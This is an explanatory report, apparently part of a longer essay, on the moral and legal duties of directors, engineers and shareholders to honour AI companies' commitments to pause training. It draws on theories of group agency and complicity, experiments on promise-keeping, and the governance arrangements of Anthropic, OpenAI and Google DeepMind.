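A particular person's duty to act can come from her job. A lifeguard, unlike the swimmers, has a duty to watch the pool, even if he finds its safety rules excessive. Similarly, an employee whose job is to halt unsafe training runs has a duty to halt this one, whether or not she agreed with the pause policy or helped to write it.

This explains why some members are bound, but it does little to explain why the engineer would be, since her job is to keep the machines running. But a role gives someone a moral duty only if the organisation's purpose is decent enough. The lookout in a gang of burglars, for example, has no moral duty to keep watch. If the chief executive is using the engineer's role to break a serious promise, her role may give her little reason to obey him. She would then be free to stop, but showing that she must would take a further argument.

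Her own promise might supply that argument. Employers commonly ask new staff to agree to follow company policies. If the engineer signed such an agreement, she promised to follow the pause policy too. This explanation has the advantage of needing no theory of group agents, only the idea that people should keep their promises. But she made the promise to the company, so the chief executive's order may release her from it. To prevent this, a company could ask staff to make the promise to someone the chief executive does not control, such as a trust that helps choose the directors.

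### Doing one's part in the company's duty

In her 2019 book *Group Duties*, the philosopher Stephanie Collins argues that an organisation's duty creates duties for its members. They should use their roles, as far as they can, to try to get the organisation to do what it ought to do. Being a member is enough to create this duty, even for someone who has promised nothing, because the organisation decides and acts through its members.

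This would require the engineer to act even if nobody asks her to. She may be the only person in the building who knows that the training run is continuing, so she should tell the safety team, and perhaps a director. She should also answer their questions honestly and keep the records they would need to intervene. Her role allows her to do all of this.

It is less clear whether she must also stop restarting the machines. Restarting them helps the company to violate its duty, so she can hardly claim to be doing it with a view to the company's fulfilling that duty. But if a colleague would take over within five minutes, her refusal would achieve nothing, whereas if she kept her job, she might persuade a director to intervene next week. A principle of promoting the company's compliance could then allow or even require her to carry on working. This result is uncomfortable, partly because people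 in well-paid jobs have an incentive to overestimate how much good they can do by staying.

Sceptics may also ask why only members have this duty, since a journalist or a shareholder's nephew might have more influence over the company than an engineer who works there. The best answer is probably that outsiders can have reasons to help a company keep its word, but they do not have this duty and so cannot be accused of neglecting it. A contractor who replaces broken machines is a borderline case, because he takes part in the company's work but has no say in its decisions and has not agreed to abide by them.

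### Complicity in the company's wrong

Christopher Kutz, a philosopher and legal scholar, starts from the individual rather than the group. In his 2000 book *Complicity*, he argues that someone who intentionally takes part in a wrong that others commit is accountable for it, even if her own contribution makes no difference. One of his main examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that the city would have burned even if one of them had not flown, but on his view this does not excuse any crew member.

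Under Kutz's principle, if continuing to train the model is wrong, the engineer shares in the wrong by playing her part, whether or not a colleague would have taken over within five minutes. She knows that she is helping to train the model and that the company promised not to train it. The principle also applies to the contractor, who has an excuse only until somebody tells him about the policy or the danger.

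Helping someone break a promise is less obviously wrong in itself. Suppose a taxi driver overhears that a man has promised to attend his brother's wedding that afternoon, but takes the man to the airport anyway. The driver knowingly helps him break the promise, but few people would say that the driver wrongs the brother. If the man had instead promised to bring his brother urgently needed medicine, it would be wrong for the driver to take him to the airport, because the brother might die.

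The engineer's situation looks more like the second case. Her contribution is serious mainly because the model is dangerous, which does not depend on the policy. The commitment can still make her contribution more serious, because people may have relied on it. For example, a government might have decided not to inspect the company, or a cloud provider might have rented it more chips, because they expected it to stop at the threshold. The company's breach would then leave people less protected than if it had never promised anything, and the engineer would be helping to cause that.

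Kutz's complicity principle gives people a reason not to take part, but it requires little of those who are already uninvolved. An employee in another department who has never worked on the model might satisfy it by doing nothing. Collins would ask that employee to raise the matter if possible.

### Ludwig's reply that only individuals act

Kirk Ludwig, a philosopher of action, argues in *From Plural to Institutional Agency* (2017) that corporate action doesn't require an agent beyond the individuals involved. He thinks talk of corporate action reduces to talk of individuals acting in roles that people have assigned to them. When a spokeswoman reads out a statement, the company has made an announcement because the relevant people accept what she says in that role as the company's statement, much as people accept a piece of paper as money.

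A reductionist of this kind can explain the committee example without giving the company a mind. A, B and C have each accepted a procedure and intend to go along with its result. If they vote on the conditions, two of them are committed to carrying out a pause they consider unnecessary, just as someone who agrees to settle an argument by tossing a coin may have to accept an outcome she dislikes. Pettit grants that once we know what each member thinks and which procedures each is disposed to accept, we know everything about the group's judgments. He and the reductionist disagree about whether the group should be called another agent.

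Heim distinguishes what a group owes outsiders from what its members owe one another, which is a reason to include the company itself in the account and not only its members. If a crew builds a shed that collapses in the rain, a worker cannot refuse to refund his share on the ground that his part was sound. Similarly, an engineer who refuses to work on a forbidden run has not kept her part of the company's promise to the public, because the promise was not divided into parts. A reductionist might answer that the public's claim is against the members taken together, which would explain why no single member can settle it.

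If Ludwig is right, a company cannot have a duty that makes no demands on any individual, so anyone who thinks a pause commitment binds a company should be able to say who has to do what. Suppose a company announces that it will pause at some threshold but never assigns anyone to check whether the model has reached it or to stop the training. French could still say that the company intends to pause, because the board followed the proper procedure in adopting the policy. On Ludwig's view, the announcement may amount to little more than the acts of the people who wrote and approved it. Pettit might share some of his doubts, because a company that has made no arrangements to act on its judgments does not function much like an agent.

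### A director, an engineer and a shareholder

On most of these theories, what a commitment requires of a member depends on what she can do. A director who can help to order a stop has the heaviest duty. Her role includes making sure the company keeps its commitments, and she can help bring about the pause as well as refuse to take part in a breach. If she votes for a stop and loses, her duty continues, because she can still ask for the test results, have her objection recorded and demand that the board either enforce the policy or repeal it openly.

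If the committee votes on the conditions, members B and C may have to sign an order for a pause that they think is a mistake. They should normally sign it, because they accepted a procedure that would sometimes go against them, and a pause does not require them to do anything terrible. This argument is harder to apply to A if the committee votes directly on whether to pause, because she believes that the model is dangerous and the safeguards are inadequate. Having accepted the procedure gives her a reason to respect the result, but it can hardly oblige her to help with something that she thinks could kill many people.

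At most, the engineer can refuse to help, report what is happening and resign. If she refuses and the training run continues without her, she has done her duty, but the company has still broken its promise. A colleague who persuades the chief executive to stop has done more for the public, but that does not show that the engineer did anything wrong.

If the engineer goes to a regulator or a journalist, Heim thinks she steps outside the group and acts for outsiders. He points out that officials of both American parties called Edward Snowden a traitor for leaking secret surveillance documents in 2013, while Snowden claimed to be acting for the world. For Heim, a whistleblower may be doing the right thing overall but still incur a "normative cost" by violating the group's norms. His description fits less well when the group is violating its own published policy. The engineer could reasonably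 reply that she is upholding the company's commitment and that the chief executive has departed from it.

Shareholders differ widely. Pettit allows that people can endorse a group's procedures without voting on them, if they have the power to leave or object, everyone knows they have it, and they do not use it. That may describe a large investor who meets the directors regularly and says nothing when the company abandons its policy. It does not describe someone who owns a few shares through a pension fund and has never heard of the policy. Even if she found out and sold her shares, another investor would own them and training would continue. A founder who holds most of the votes can replace the directors, so his duties are much closer to theirs.

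### When everyone who made the commitment has left

Suppose that ten years after the company adopted the policy, all its founders, directors and employees from that time have gone. If the commitment consisted only of what those people owed one another, nobody would be left at the company to keep it.

Theories on which the company is the agent handle turnover more easily. French's decision structure can stay in place while the people in it change. Morrison and Mota describe a "corporate mind" of long-lived beliefs about how the world is and intentions about how it will be, which drives the organisation's actions. Pettit adds that members must treat the group's past statements as things "we" said, or those statements would not influence what the group does next. On this view, a new director cannot dismiss the pause policy as something other people once wrote. Everyday practice supports this.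 A bank that lends money to a company for thirty years expects to be repaid, though it knows the managers who signed the loan will have retired by then.

Successors inherit the duties of their predecessors' roles, because these belong to the position, but not their predecessors' personal promises. Collins's principle applies to whoever is a member now, and Kutz's applies to whoever takes part in the breach. Ludwig can also say that a role's tasks pass from one holder to the next, provided people continue to recognise the role. A new head of safety might therefore have to stop a training run under a policy she had no part in making. A new engineer is in the same position as the engineer in the original example.

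The new directors might object that people who left long ago should not control what they do. The objection has some force, since the founders may have known much less about the risks. But the new directors are free to repeal or improve the policy. If they repeal it, members of the public who relied on the promise have the same complaint against the company as if the original directors had repealed it.

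A change of structure may matter more than a change of people. Suppose a larger company buys the developer, dissolves its board and moves all the engineers into a division with its own rules. Everyone who worked under the pause policy still does the same work on the same models. Yet on French's view, the agent that made the commitment may no longer exist. The buyer would be bound only if it had taken over the promise along with the models, or had given the public reason to think so.

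## Experiments on promises made in and by groups

An employee's urge to keep her company's promise may not match her duty to keep it, and experiments can measure the urge. In most of them, strangers promise to share some money and then decide in private whether to share it. The experimenter can change one feature at a time, such as who made the promise or whether the person deciding has a teammate to consult.

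### Promises among members of a group

Psychologists study cooperation with games called social dilemmas, in which each player earns more by keeping her own money, but all of them would earn more if everyone gave theirs to the group. Players cooperate much more when they discuss the game beforehand. *The Group Discussion Effect* (Meleady, Hopthrow and Crisp, 2013) describes a 1977 experiment by Robyn Dawes and colleagues in which 27% of players cooperated without discussion, 35% after discussing something irrelevant and 74% after discussing the game. When players also declared what they intended to do, 84% cooperated, which was not significantly higher than after discussing the game alone.

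There are two main explanations for why discussion increases cooperation. It might make players identify with the group and care more about what the others earn, or it might lead them to commit to cooperating and then keep their word. The difference matters for a company that has promised to pause. If commitment explains the effect, an engineer whom nobody asked to agree to the policy would lack the motive to uphold it, however loyal she is to her colleagues.

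Orbell, van de Kragt and Dawes (1988) tested explanations for why discussion increases cooperation by changing who would benefit (*Explaining Discussion-Induced Cooperation*). They divided 14 people at a time into two groups of seven and gave each person $6 to keep or give away. If someone gave the money away, six other people received $2 each. When people expected their gifts to go to their own group, discussion raised the proportion who gave from 38% to 79%. In some sessions, the experimenters announced after the discussion that the gifts would go to the other group instead. In those sessions 59% still gave, compared with 30% of those who had not talked.

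Meleady and colleagues take the 59% as evidence that people honour a commitment even when someone else benefits. But the fall from 79% suggests that some people had been giving for their own group's sake. Among people who knew from the start that the other group would benefit, only 29% gave after a discussion.

In a second experiment, the same researchers examined the promises people made while talking. Promises predicted cooperation only in groups where everyone promised. In other groups, those who had promised were no more likely to cooperate than those who had not. This resembles Gilbert's view that nobody is committed until the last person has expressed readiness. However, the researchers did not choose which groups would promise unanimously, so unanimous promising may just have been a sign that a group was already keen to cooperate. According to Meleady and colleagues, most researchers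 now think that promises from a majority are enough, which a company with thousands of employees could get more easily than promises from everyone.

Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland (1994), in *Communication, commitment, and cooperation in social dilemmas*, separated the two explanations. In an experiment with 441 female undergraduates, they varied whether groups could talk and how much good each contribution would do. Someone who gives because she cares about the group should give less when her gift achieves little, but someone who is keeping her word should give anyway. Discussion increased cooperation about as much whether contributions achieved a lot or a little. Meleady and colleagues report that when a contribution made little difference, cooperation was still 30% higher with discussion than without it.

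This result is relevant to the engineer whose colleague would take over within five minutes if she stopped restarting the machines. Someone who had made a promise might refuse to continue even though her refusal would achieve nothing. But unlike the engineer, the players had all taken part in the discussion that produced the commitment.

Later work mostly supports the view that group identity is not enough. In an experiment by Bouas and Komorita (1996), groups that discussed an irrelevant topic identified with one another as strongly as groups that discussed the game, but they cooperated less. *Encouraging cooperation*, a later test of the two explanations, found that simply sorting people into groups could create solidarity, but that its effects were relatively weak. It also found that people cooperated more after working together on an unrelated coordination task, apparently because the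 task brought cooperative norms to mind. This supports a third explanation, that talking makes people think of social norms, which they then follow. Bicchieri (2002) prefers this explanation to group identity in *Covenants without Swords*. If so, a company could encourage its staff to respect a pause without getting a promise from each of them.

Groups can also commit their members to accepting the result of a procedure. Braver and Wilson (1986) told groups of nine that if three members gave up their own money, those who did not pay would receive a bonus. Every group decided to draw lots to choose who would pay. Of the people chosen, 71% paid, although their decisions were anonymous. They had accepted the lottery before knowing whom it would pick, much as members of a safety committee might accept a voting rule before knowing the result. At that rate, if each person decided independently,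 all three would have paid only about 36% of the time. A pause that needs several people to do something unwelcome could therefore fail even if most of them are conscientious.

Fear of exposure does not seem to explain why people keep these commitments. Kerr and three colleagues (1997) told some groups that the recording of their discussion had been destroyed and that nobody would learn who had contributed. Members of these groups cooperated as much as people who expected their group to find out what they had done. This is mildly encouraging for a pause, because outsiders usually cannot see whether a company is still training a model.

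### Promises made by someone else

An engineer who joins a company after it publishes a pause commitment inherits a promise that other people made. In the experiment closest to her situation, Vanberg switched people's partners after they had exchanged promises (*Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, 2008).

The subjects were 192 students in Jena, Germany, who played eight rounds with different partners. In each round, two students sent each other short messages, and the computer then picked one of them to make a choice. That student could keep €14 and leave the other with nothing, or take €10 and give the other a five-in-six chance of €12. About 79% of the messages contained a promise to make the more generous choice.

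Before the decision, Vanberg gave half of the deciders a new partner. These deciders knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier conversation to see whether someone else had promised that person the generous choice. The partners did not know whether he had switched them, so those who had received a promise had the same reason to expect the money either way.

| What the decider had promised | What the partner had been promised | Generous choices |
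|---|---|---|
| Promised this partner | A promise from the decider | 73% |
| Made no promise to this partner (no switch) | Nothing | 52% |
| Promised someone else | A promise from another student | 54% |
| Promised someone else | Nothing | 52% |
| Promised nobody | A promise from another student | 54% |
| Promised nobody | Nothing | 56% |

Students tended to keep their own promises, but a promise that someone else had made to their partner did not significantly change how they treated that partner, even though they realised that such a partner expected more from them. Making a promise to one partner also did not make them more generous to another. Vanberg concluded that people want to keep their word for its own sake, and that a wish not to disappoint others cannot explain the effect of promising.

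In a compatible result, *Promises, expectations, and social cooperation* (Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer, 2019) identified three motives for keeping promises, including a sense of duty that did not depend on whether the other person expected the promise to be kept. But some of the apparent effect of promises may come from contact between people. Ismayilov and Potters (2016) ran a similar game in which some players could write whatever they liked and others could not mention the experiment. The cooperation rate was 54% in the first group and 52% in the second.

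Vanberg's result is discouraging for anyone relying on a pause commitment. The engineer may know that the public expects a pause because of something a former chief executive said, and still feel no more pressure to stop than if he had never said it. About half of the students were generous without having promised anything, so she might well stop for some other reason, such as the danger, but then the company's promise would have had little to do with it.

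However, the students in Jena had no connection with the people whose promises they inherited. They had no shared employer whose policies they had agreed to follow. So the experiment is good evidence that people do not take on a stranger's promise, but much weaker evidence about whether they would take on their organisation's. A better test would have a team make a promise, replace some of its members, and see whether the newcomers keep it. The experimenter could tell some newcomers about the promise when they joined and ask others to repeat it. Vanberg's figures suggest that repeating it would help, since students were 19 percentage points more likely to be generous to someone they had promised than to someone with another student's promise.

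### Whether acting together creates a sense of obligation

Gilbert thinks that people who act together owe each other something even if they never exchanged promises. Javier Gomez-Lavin and Matthew Rachar tested whether other people agree by asking them to judge short stories about people doing things together. *Normativity in Joint Action* (2019) reports six studies whose results generally favoured Gilbert's view over Bratman's, as participants tended to think that people acting together had obligations to one another.

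Their later paper, *Why We Need a New Normativism about Collective Action* (2022), complicated this result. Gilbert holds that someone who wants to leave a joint activity needs the others' agreement. Participants generally thought so only when the people in the story had explicitly promised. On this evidence, a founder who promised his fellow founders to stop at a danger threshold would need their agreement to back out. An engineer who had merely got used to saying "our commitment" in meetings might owe her colleagues an explanation if she abandoned it, but she would not need their permission.

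Judgements about stories are limited evidence. People may judge a character more strictly than they would judge themselves with a salary at stake, and most people could be wrong about what we owe each other. But Gilbert relies heavily on what participants in everyday activities ordinarily understand, so evidence that they understand something different would count against her view.

John Michael and his colleagues study the feeling of being committed, which can arise without any agreement. In *The Sense of Commitment* (2016), Michael, Sebanz and Knoblich proposed that people can feel committed because they think someone else is relying on them. In *Investing in Commitment* (2018), Székely and Michael had people play a two-player computer game that became increasingly boring. Players kept going longer when they believed their partner had put more effort into it.

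If this effect carries over to work, it could make a pause harder to carry out. Suppose the engineer's teammates have spent several nights keeping the training run going. Their effort may make her feel committed to the run, even though the company has promised to stop it. She has seen her colleagues' work but knows only in the abstract that the public is relying on the promise.

### Groups that make promises to outsiders

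The promises discussed so far were between individuals or within a group, but a company that announces a pause commitment is a group making a promise to outsiders. Groups often treat outsiders worse than individuals treat one another. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut et al., 2003) combined 130 comparisons between individuals and groups in games where the players' interests partly conflicted. Groups were generally more competitive, especially when members had to reach a joint decision, when the two sides could communicate freely, and when their interests conflicted severely. A leadership team deciding whether to give up months of progress would face at least the joint decision and the severe conflict of interests.

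*Teams Promise But Do Not Deliver* (Nielsen, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2019) examined promises directly, rather than competitiveness, mostly with undergraduates at Ohio State University. The second player could send a message, and then the first player chose whether to take a safe $5 or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player could take $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and give the first a five-in-six chance of $12.

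In some sessions the players were individuals, and in others they were teams of two who discussed each decision in a private chat and had to agree. There were 42 pairs of individuals and 40 pairs of teams. Teams made clear promises to cooperate about as often as individuals did (56% of messages against 57%), but they kept only 27% of them, while individuals kept 60%. Teams that could not send messages cooperated 21% of the time, so a team's promise was very weak evidence that it would cooperate.

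The teams on the other side still took the promises seriously. The share of teams that chose to trust rose from 30% to 53% when messages were allowed. On average this was a mistake, because trusting a team that had promised to cooperate returned only $2.70, less than the $5 guaranteed for not trusting. Trusting an individual who had made the same promise returned about $6. A government that relaxed its oversight because a company had promised to pause could make the same mistake.

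Nielsen and colleagues also tested whether team members broke their promises out of loyalty, to earn more for their teammates. They ran further sessions in which one member decided alone but both members received the same payment. These deciders cooperated at rates of 61% and 65% in two versions of the experiment, compared with 45% for individuals and about 25% for teams that decided jointly. The extra sessions took place more than two years after the original ones, but a new sample of individuals behaved much as the first had.

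The more likely explanation is that teammates helped each other justify breaking the promise. In one chat, a player asked whether their choice made her a bad person, and her teammate replied, "yeah but me too so whatever… worth the guilt". Some teams wrote a message promising not to take the larger payment after they had already decided to take it. By contrast, a person deciding alone had nobody to reassure her, and her silent teammate could probably work out from his payment what she had done.

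Groups may not always be less trustworthy than individuals. In games without promises, Kugler and colleagues (2007) found that three-person teams returned the same share of the money entrusted to them as individuals did, while Song (2008) found that people representing a group returned less. But of these experiments, Nielsen's most closely resembles the case of a company making a public promise, and its result gives reason to doubt such promises.

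Who takes part in a discussion helps to explain why discussion improves behaviour in one kind of experiment and worsens it in another. In a social dilemma, the people talking all gain if everybody cooperates, whereas the members of Nielsen's teams gained by breaking a promise to somebody outside the conversation. The public is also absent when executives meet to decide whether their safeguards are good enough to continue training. A company might do better to give the decision to one named person and let others see what she decides, as long as she is not the person with the most to gain from continuing.

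Real social divisions may also weaken the effect of talking. Most earlier experiments divided people by trivial or artificial labels, but *Beyond Colors* (Di Bartolomeo, Papa and Pelloni, 2025) studied Italian and non-Italian students at a university. Communication did not significantly increase cooperation between them, but exchanging promises did. A company that publishes a pause commitment receives no promise from the public in return, so an agreement between two AI companies to pause together would be closer to the exchange in this experiment.

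### How a company differs from a laboratory group

None of these experiments tested the staff of AI companies, and most of the subjects were students who had little to lose. A student in Jena gave up €4 by keeping her promise, and nobody could dismiss her or order her to take the money. An engineer who refuses to continue may lose her salary, and her manager can tell her that the decision is not hers. Both differences probably make a pause less likely than the percentages suggest.

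Competition adds a further difficulty, because a company that pauses may lose customers to a rival that carries on, and the rival could build the dangerous model even if the company's staff keep their promise. In a social dilemma, by contrast, a group that cooperates ends up better off than one that does not. None of the experiments on promises included a rival who could undo the benefit of keeping one.

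Other differences point the opposite way. Breaking a promise in the laboratory cost someone a few euros or dollars, whereas breaking a pause commitment might lead to deaths, and people who would cheat a stranger out of a small sum may well refuse to risk that. Colleagues also meet again the next day, while most of these experiments prevented the players from learning who had let them down. It is therefore safer to rely on the experiments' comparisons (for example, that people keep their own promises more reliably than other people's) than to predict what percentage of engineers would stop work.

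### What the results mean for the theories

The experiments on discussion are hard to explain if a commitment is only an intention that each person may drop at will. Players often gave up money even when it did little good and nobody would know. Bratman can reply that they had assured one another, and that people have a moral duty not to betray such assurances. The players may instead have wanted to be consistent, which would make the commitment binding only in the rational sense. Vanberg's results count against the consistency explanation. A student who just wanted to act as she had said she would should have been more generous to a new partner as well, but students were more generous only to the person they had promised. They behaved as if they had a directed obligation to that person.

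This supports part of Gilbert's theory, since she too thinks the parties to a commitment owe it to one another to keep it. The evidence gives less support to her claim that people can take on such obligations through their conduct and then need permission to leave. The choice between the two theories may make little practical difference for founders who explicitly agreed to a pause, but the experiments do little to support applying Gilbert's theory to staff who never agreed to anything.

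Theories on which the company itself makes the promise face a different difficulty. Pettit says that members must treat the group's past statements as things "we" said if the group is to function as an agent. Within minutes, Nielsen's teams failed to do this, although each team still consisted of the same two people who had written the promise. Unlike a pair of students, a company has records, rules and officers, which may make it better at keeping its word. If so, its reliability depends more on those arrangements than on its members' attachment to the promise.

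The experiments do not refute Collins's claim that members have a duty to help their organisation do what it ought to do, because people can neglect a duty they have. But they suggest that an engineer who joins after the promise will often not feel such a duty unless someone asks her to make the promise herself. Even then, she may break it if she makes that decision jointly with colleagues who would all prefer to continue development.

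## Who controls a pause inside the company, and what they gain or lose

A company pauses only if someone with authority orders a pause. Someone may also be able to end the pause early or rewrite the policy that called for it. At the leading AI companies, a few executives and directors hold these powers, and engineers have none of them. Many of those executives and directors own shares, so a pause can cost them money.

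### Why a board can undo its own policy

Anthropic, OpenAI's main business and Google's parent company are all Delaware corporations, and Delaware law puts a corporation's directors in charge of its business. Directors owe the corporation and its shareholders two main duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company rather than for themselves. If they have done both, a court will rarely ask whether their decision was wise. This principle, the business judgment rule, protects a board equally whether it pauses training or declines to.

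A board can repeal a pause policy that it or an earlier board adopted, because a board resolution has no more authority than a later one. Directors who tried to bind their successors permanently would be taking away judgement that the successors are supposed to exercise. A director who votes for repeal therefore does not normally breach any duty to the company, although she may wrong people who relied on the policy. While the policy stands, she has less freedom if a statute requires the company to follow it, because directors may not knowingly have the company break the law.

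Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Willison (2026) quotes the purpose in Anthropic's 2021 certificate of incorporation, which was to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's improvement. A director could cite this purpose to support a pause, because training a model that the company cannot protect is not responsible, or to oppose one, because Anthropic believes that the world may become less safe if careful developers fall behind careless ones. The company's legal form therefore permits but does not require its directors to choose a pause that costs shareholders money. Members of the public endangered by a model cannot sue over how the directors balance these interests.

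A company could make its commitment harder to undo by putting it in the certificate of incorporation, which directors can amend only with a shareholder vote. It could also require the consent of an outsider, such as a trust or a charity. Each of these measures adds a key to the lock in Gilbert's comparison, but the protection an extra key gives depends on who holds it. A shareholder vote adds little protection if one founder has most of the votes and also chooses the directors, because the founder then controls both decisions.

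A waiting period would be easier to adopt. If a repeal took effect only after six months, the board could not drop the policy the night before a training run crossed the threshold. But the board could also repeal the waiting period, unless that too was in the certificate.

### Who can stop and restart training at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, gives most decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. Under version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, these two make "the ultimate determination" about whether a risk assessment is adequate and about any resulting plans to develop or deploy models. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with no financial interest in the company.

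The two officers can pause development without a pause clause. Anthropic added a sentence in April clarifying that it may stop development whenever it thinks that is appropriate. The officers can also end a pause they have ordered, and the policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between them. The Responsible Scaling Officer is the closest Anthropic has to an employee whose job is to halt unsafe training, but that person's independence depends on who can dismiss them.

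The Trust has a veto in one situation. Anthropic may conclude that AI systems like its own are creating a high level of risk, but want to continue because its own models add little to the danger rivals already pose. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the risk report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the company's reasoning first, so they have a good deal of influence over whether the argument plays a major role. If they decide instead that the safeguards are good enough, they need nobody else's approval.

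The same two officers propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust. The Trust can object to a change but cannot block it. Anthropic promises to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so the public might have no warning. Between 24 February and 8 July 2026, the company put five versions into force. Some changes added oversight. In April, the Trust gained the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. Others reduced oversight slightly. Since July, for example, Anthropic has had to show its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance.

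The Trust's main power is over the board. It can elect and remove a majority of the directors but cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. If he ordered a forbidden training run to continue, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they elected to overrule him, or replace them with directors who would. That could take longer than the run. The Trust's power to remove directors may still make them listen when it objects.

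Anthropic's seven co-founders have separate power through a single special share, which they control together. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The founders decide by majority how to vote it, so any four of them can outvote all the public investors combined, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders can even overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. Employees other than the founders have a class of shares with votes on a few special matters, and thezvi describes those votes as almost entirely proportional to the stock they have pledged to charity. The engineer may therefore have a small say in whether the Trust keeps its powers, but none in whether training stops.

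Shareholders do not vote on individual training runs, so in a dispute over a pause the board's majority should prevail over the founders. But the board would have to rely on the founders to carry out a pause even if all seven opposed it, because they run the computers. Dario Amodei is chief executive, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists other founders as chief compute officer, chief science officer and chief architect.

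### What an engineer can report

The engineer's best official option is to report the forbidden run. Anthropic's policy allows staff to report possible breaches, anonymously or by name, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not work for that officer. The company promises to investigate promptly and to protect those who report from retaliation. It must update the board quarterly on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and promptly tell the board about any substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk. Its contracts with employees may not prevent them from raising safety concerns publicly. Since early 2026, staff have also been able to inquire informally about a possible violation.

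The arrangement is weakest when the chief executive breaks the policy. The policy guarantees access to a board member only for reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer. A report about the chief executive might go to two people who work under him. If they did not substantiate it, the board might first hear of it in a quarterly update, after the training run had finished.

Another difficulty is that staff can only report breaches of the policy. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have formally decided that the safeguards are adequate, an engineer who disagrees has no breach to report, because the policy entitles those two to make that judgement. An outside review that Anthropic commissions about once a year would not help her much either, because it covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right. She might do better to take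 her objection to one of the 200 or more colleagues who can read the full risk report and find the flaw in it.

### OpenAI's Charter and its safety committee

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made an unusually strong promise to stop. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The Charter said the promise might apply, for example, if the other project had a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years.

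This promise would require OpenAI both to pause and to help a competitor win. But OpenAI decides whether another project shares its values, how close that project is to building AGI, and what counts as assistance. A rival that thought it qualified would have no way to make OpenAI keep the promise.

TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* describes the Charter as committing both the lab and its workers, and reports that Amodei wrote most of it while at OpenAI. He and his six co-founders later left to start a competitor. They do not seem to have broken the Charter by doing so, because the promise to stop competing was OpenAI's and they no longer worked there.

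OpenAI changed its structure in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which received about a quarter of the shares. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, agreed not to oppose the change on certain terms:

- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
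- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' returns.
- A safety and security committee of the Foundation's board can require safeguards, and can halt the release of a model even if it would otherwise be permissible to release it.
- The chair of that committee may not be a director of the company.
- The company must give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

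This is a stronger check than Anthropic's Trust in one respect, because the committee can halt a release without first replacing directors. The second term also removes a conflict that remains for Anthropic's directors, who must weigh shareholders' interests even when a model may be unsafe. But the terms mention halting releases, not training, so the engineer's training run might continue while the committee kept the finished model from customers. The committee's independence is also limited, since nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when OpenAI restructured.

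A board can have the authority to overrule a chief executive and still fail. OpenAI's earlier board had no duty to increase profits when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned within five days, after pressure from investors and from staff who held valuable equity.

### A pledge that its beneficiaries could not claim

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. The company publicly promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the team's work over the next four years.

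Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That month, Fortune reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and had never given it close to 20%. Altman acknowledged that the company had a lot more to do on safety.

Unlike many pause commitments, the pledge gave a number and identified people who would notice if the company did not deliver. If OpenAI owed the computing power to anyone, it was to this team. But the team could not make the company provide it. Its leaders could only ask the executives who had made the promise, and those executives also had to supply the teams building products. The wording also made it harder to complain, because the company had four years to deliver and could say that most of the computing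 power would come later.

A contract could have helped by stating how much the team would receive each quarter and who would settle a dispute. Publishing how much the team received would have helped less. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, report that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work. That figure doesn't entitle Anthropic's safety researchers to any computing power, but it would let them and others notice if the share fell.

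### A unit inside a listed company

Google DeepMind is part of Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, is a listed corporation without a public benefit purpose. DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure after Google bought the company in 2014, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the talks had ended without one. The head of Google DeepMind can delay a model only as long as Google's chief executive and Alphabet's board allow it. Alphabet's two founders hold just over half of its votes, so outside shareholders could not impose or prevent a pause.

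Alphabet's directors may still choose to pause. They could argue that a disaster would ruin the company, and the business judgment rule would very probably protect them. Alphabet can also afford a pause better than Anthropic can. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* notes that Anthropic earns substantially all its revenue from AI tools, whereas Google has an advertising business to fall back on. A company with weaker formal protections might therefore find a pause easier to bear than one set up with safety in mind.

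### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November 2026, the largest initial public offering on record according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Companies that sell shares to the public must describe the risks to buyers in a prospectus. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed pre-training a new model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft. It warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

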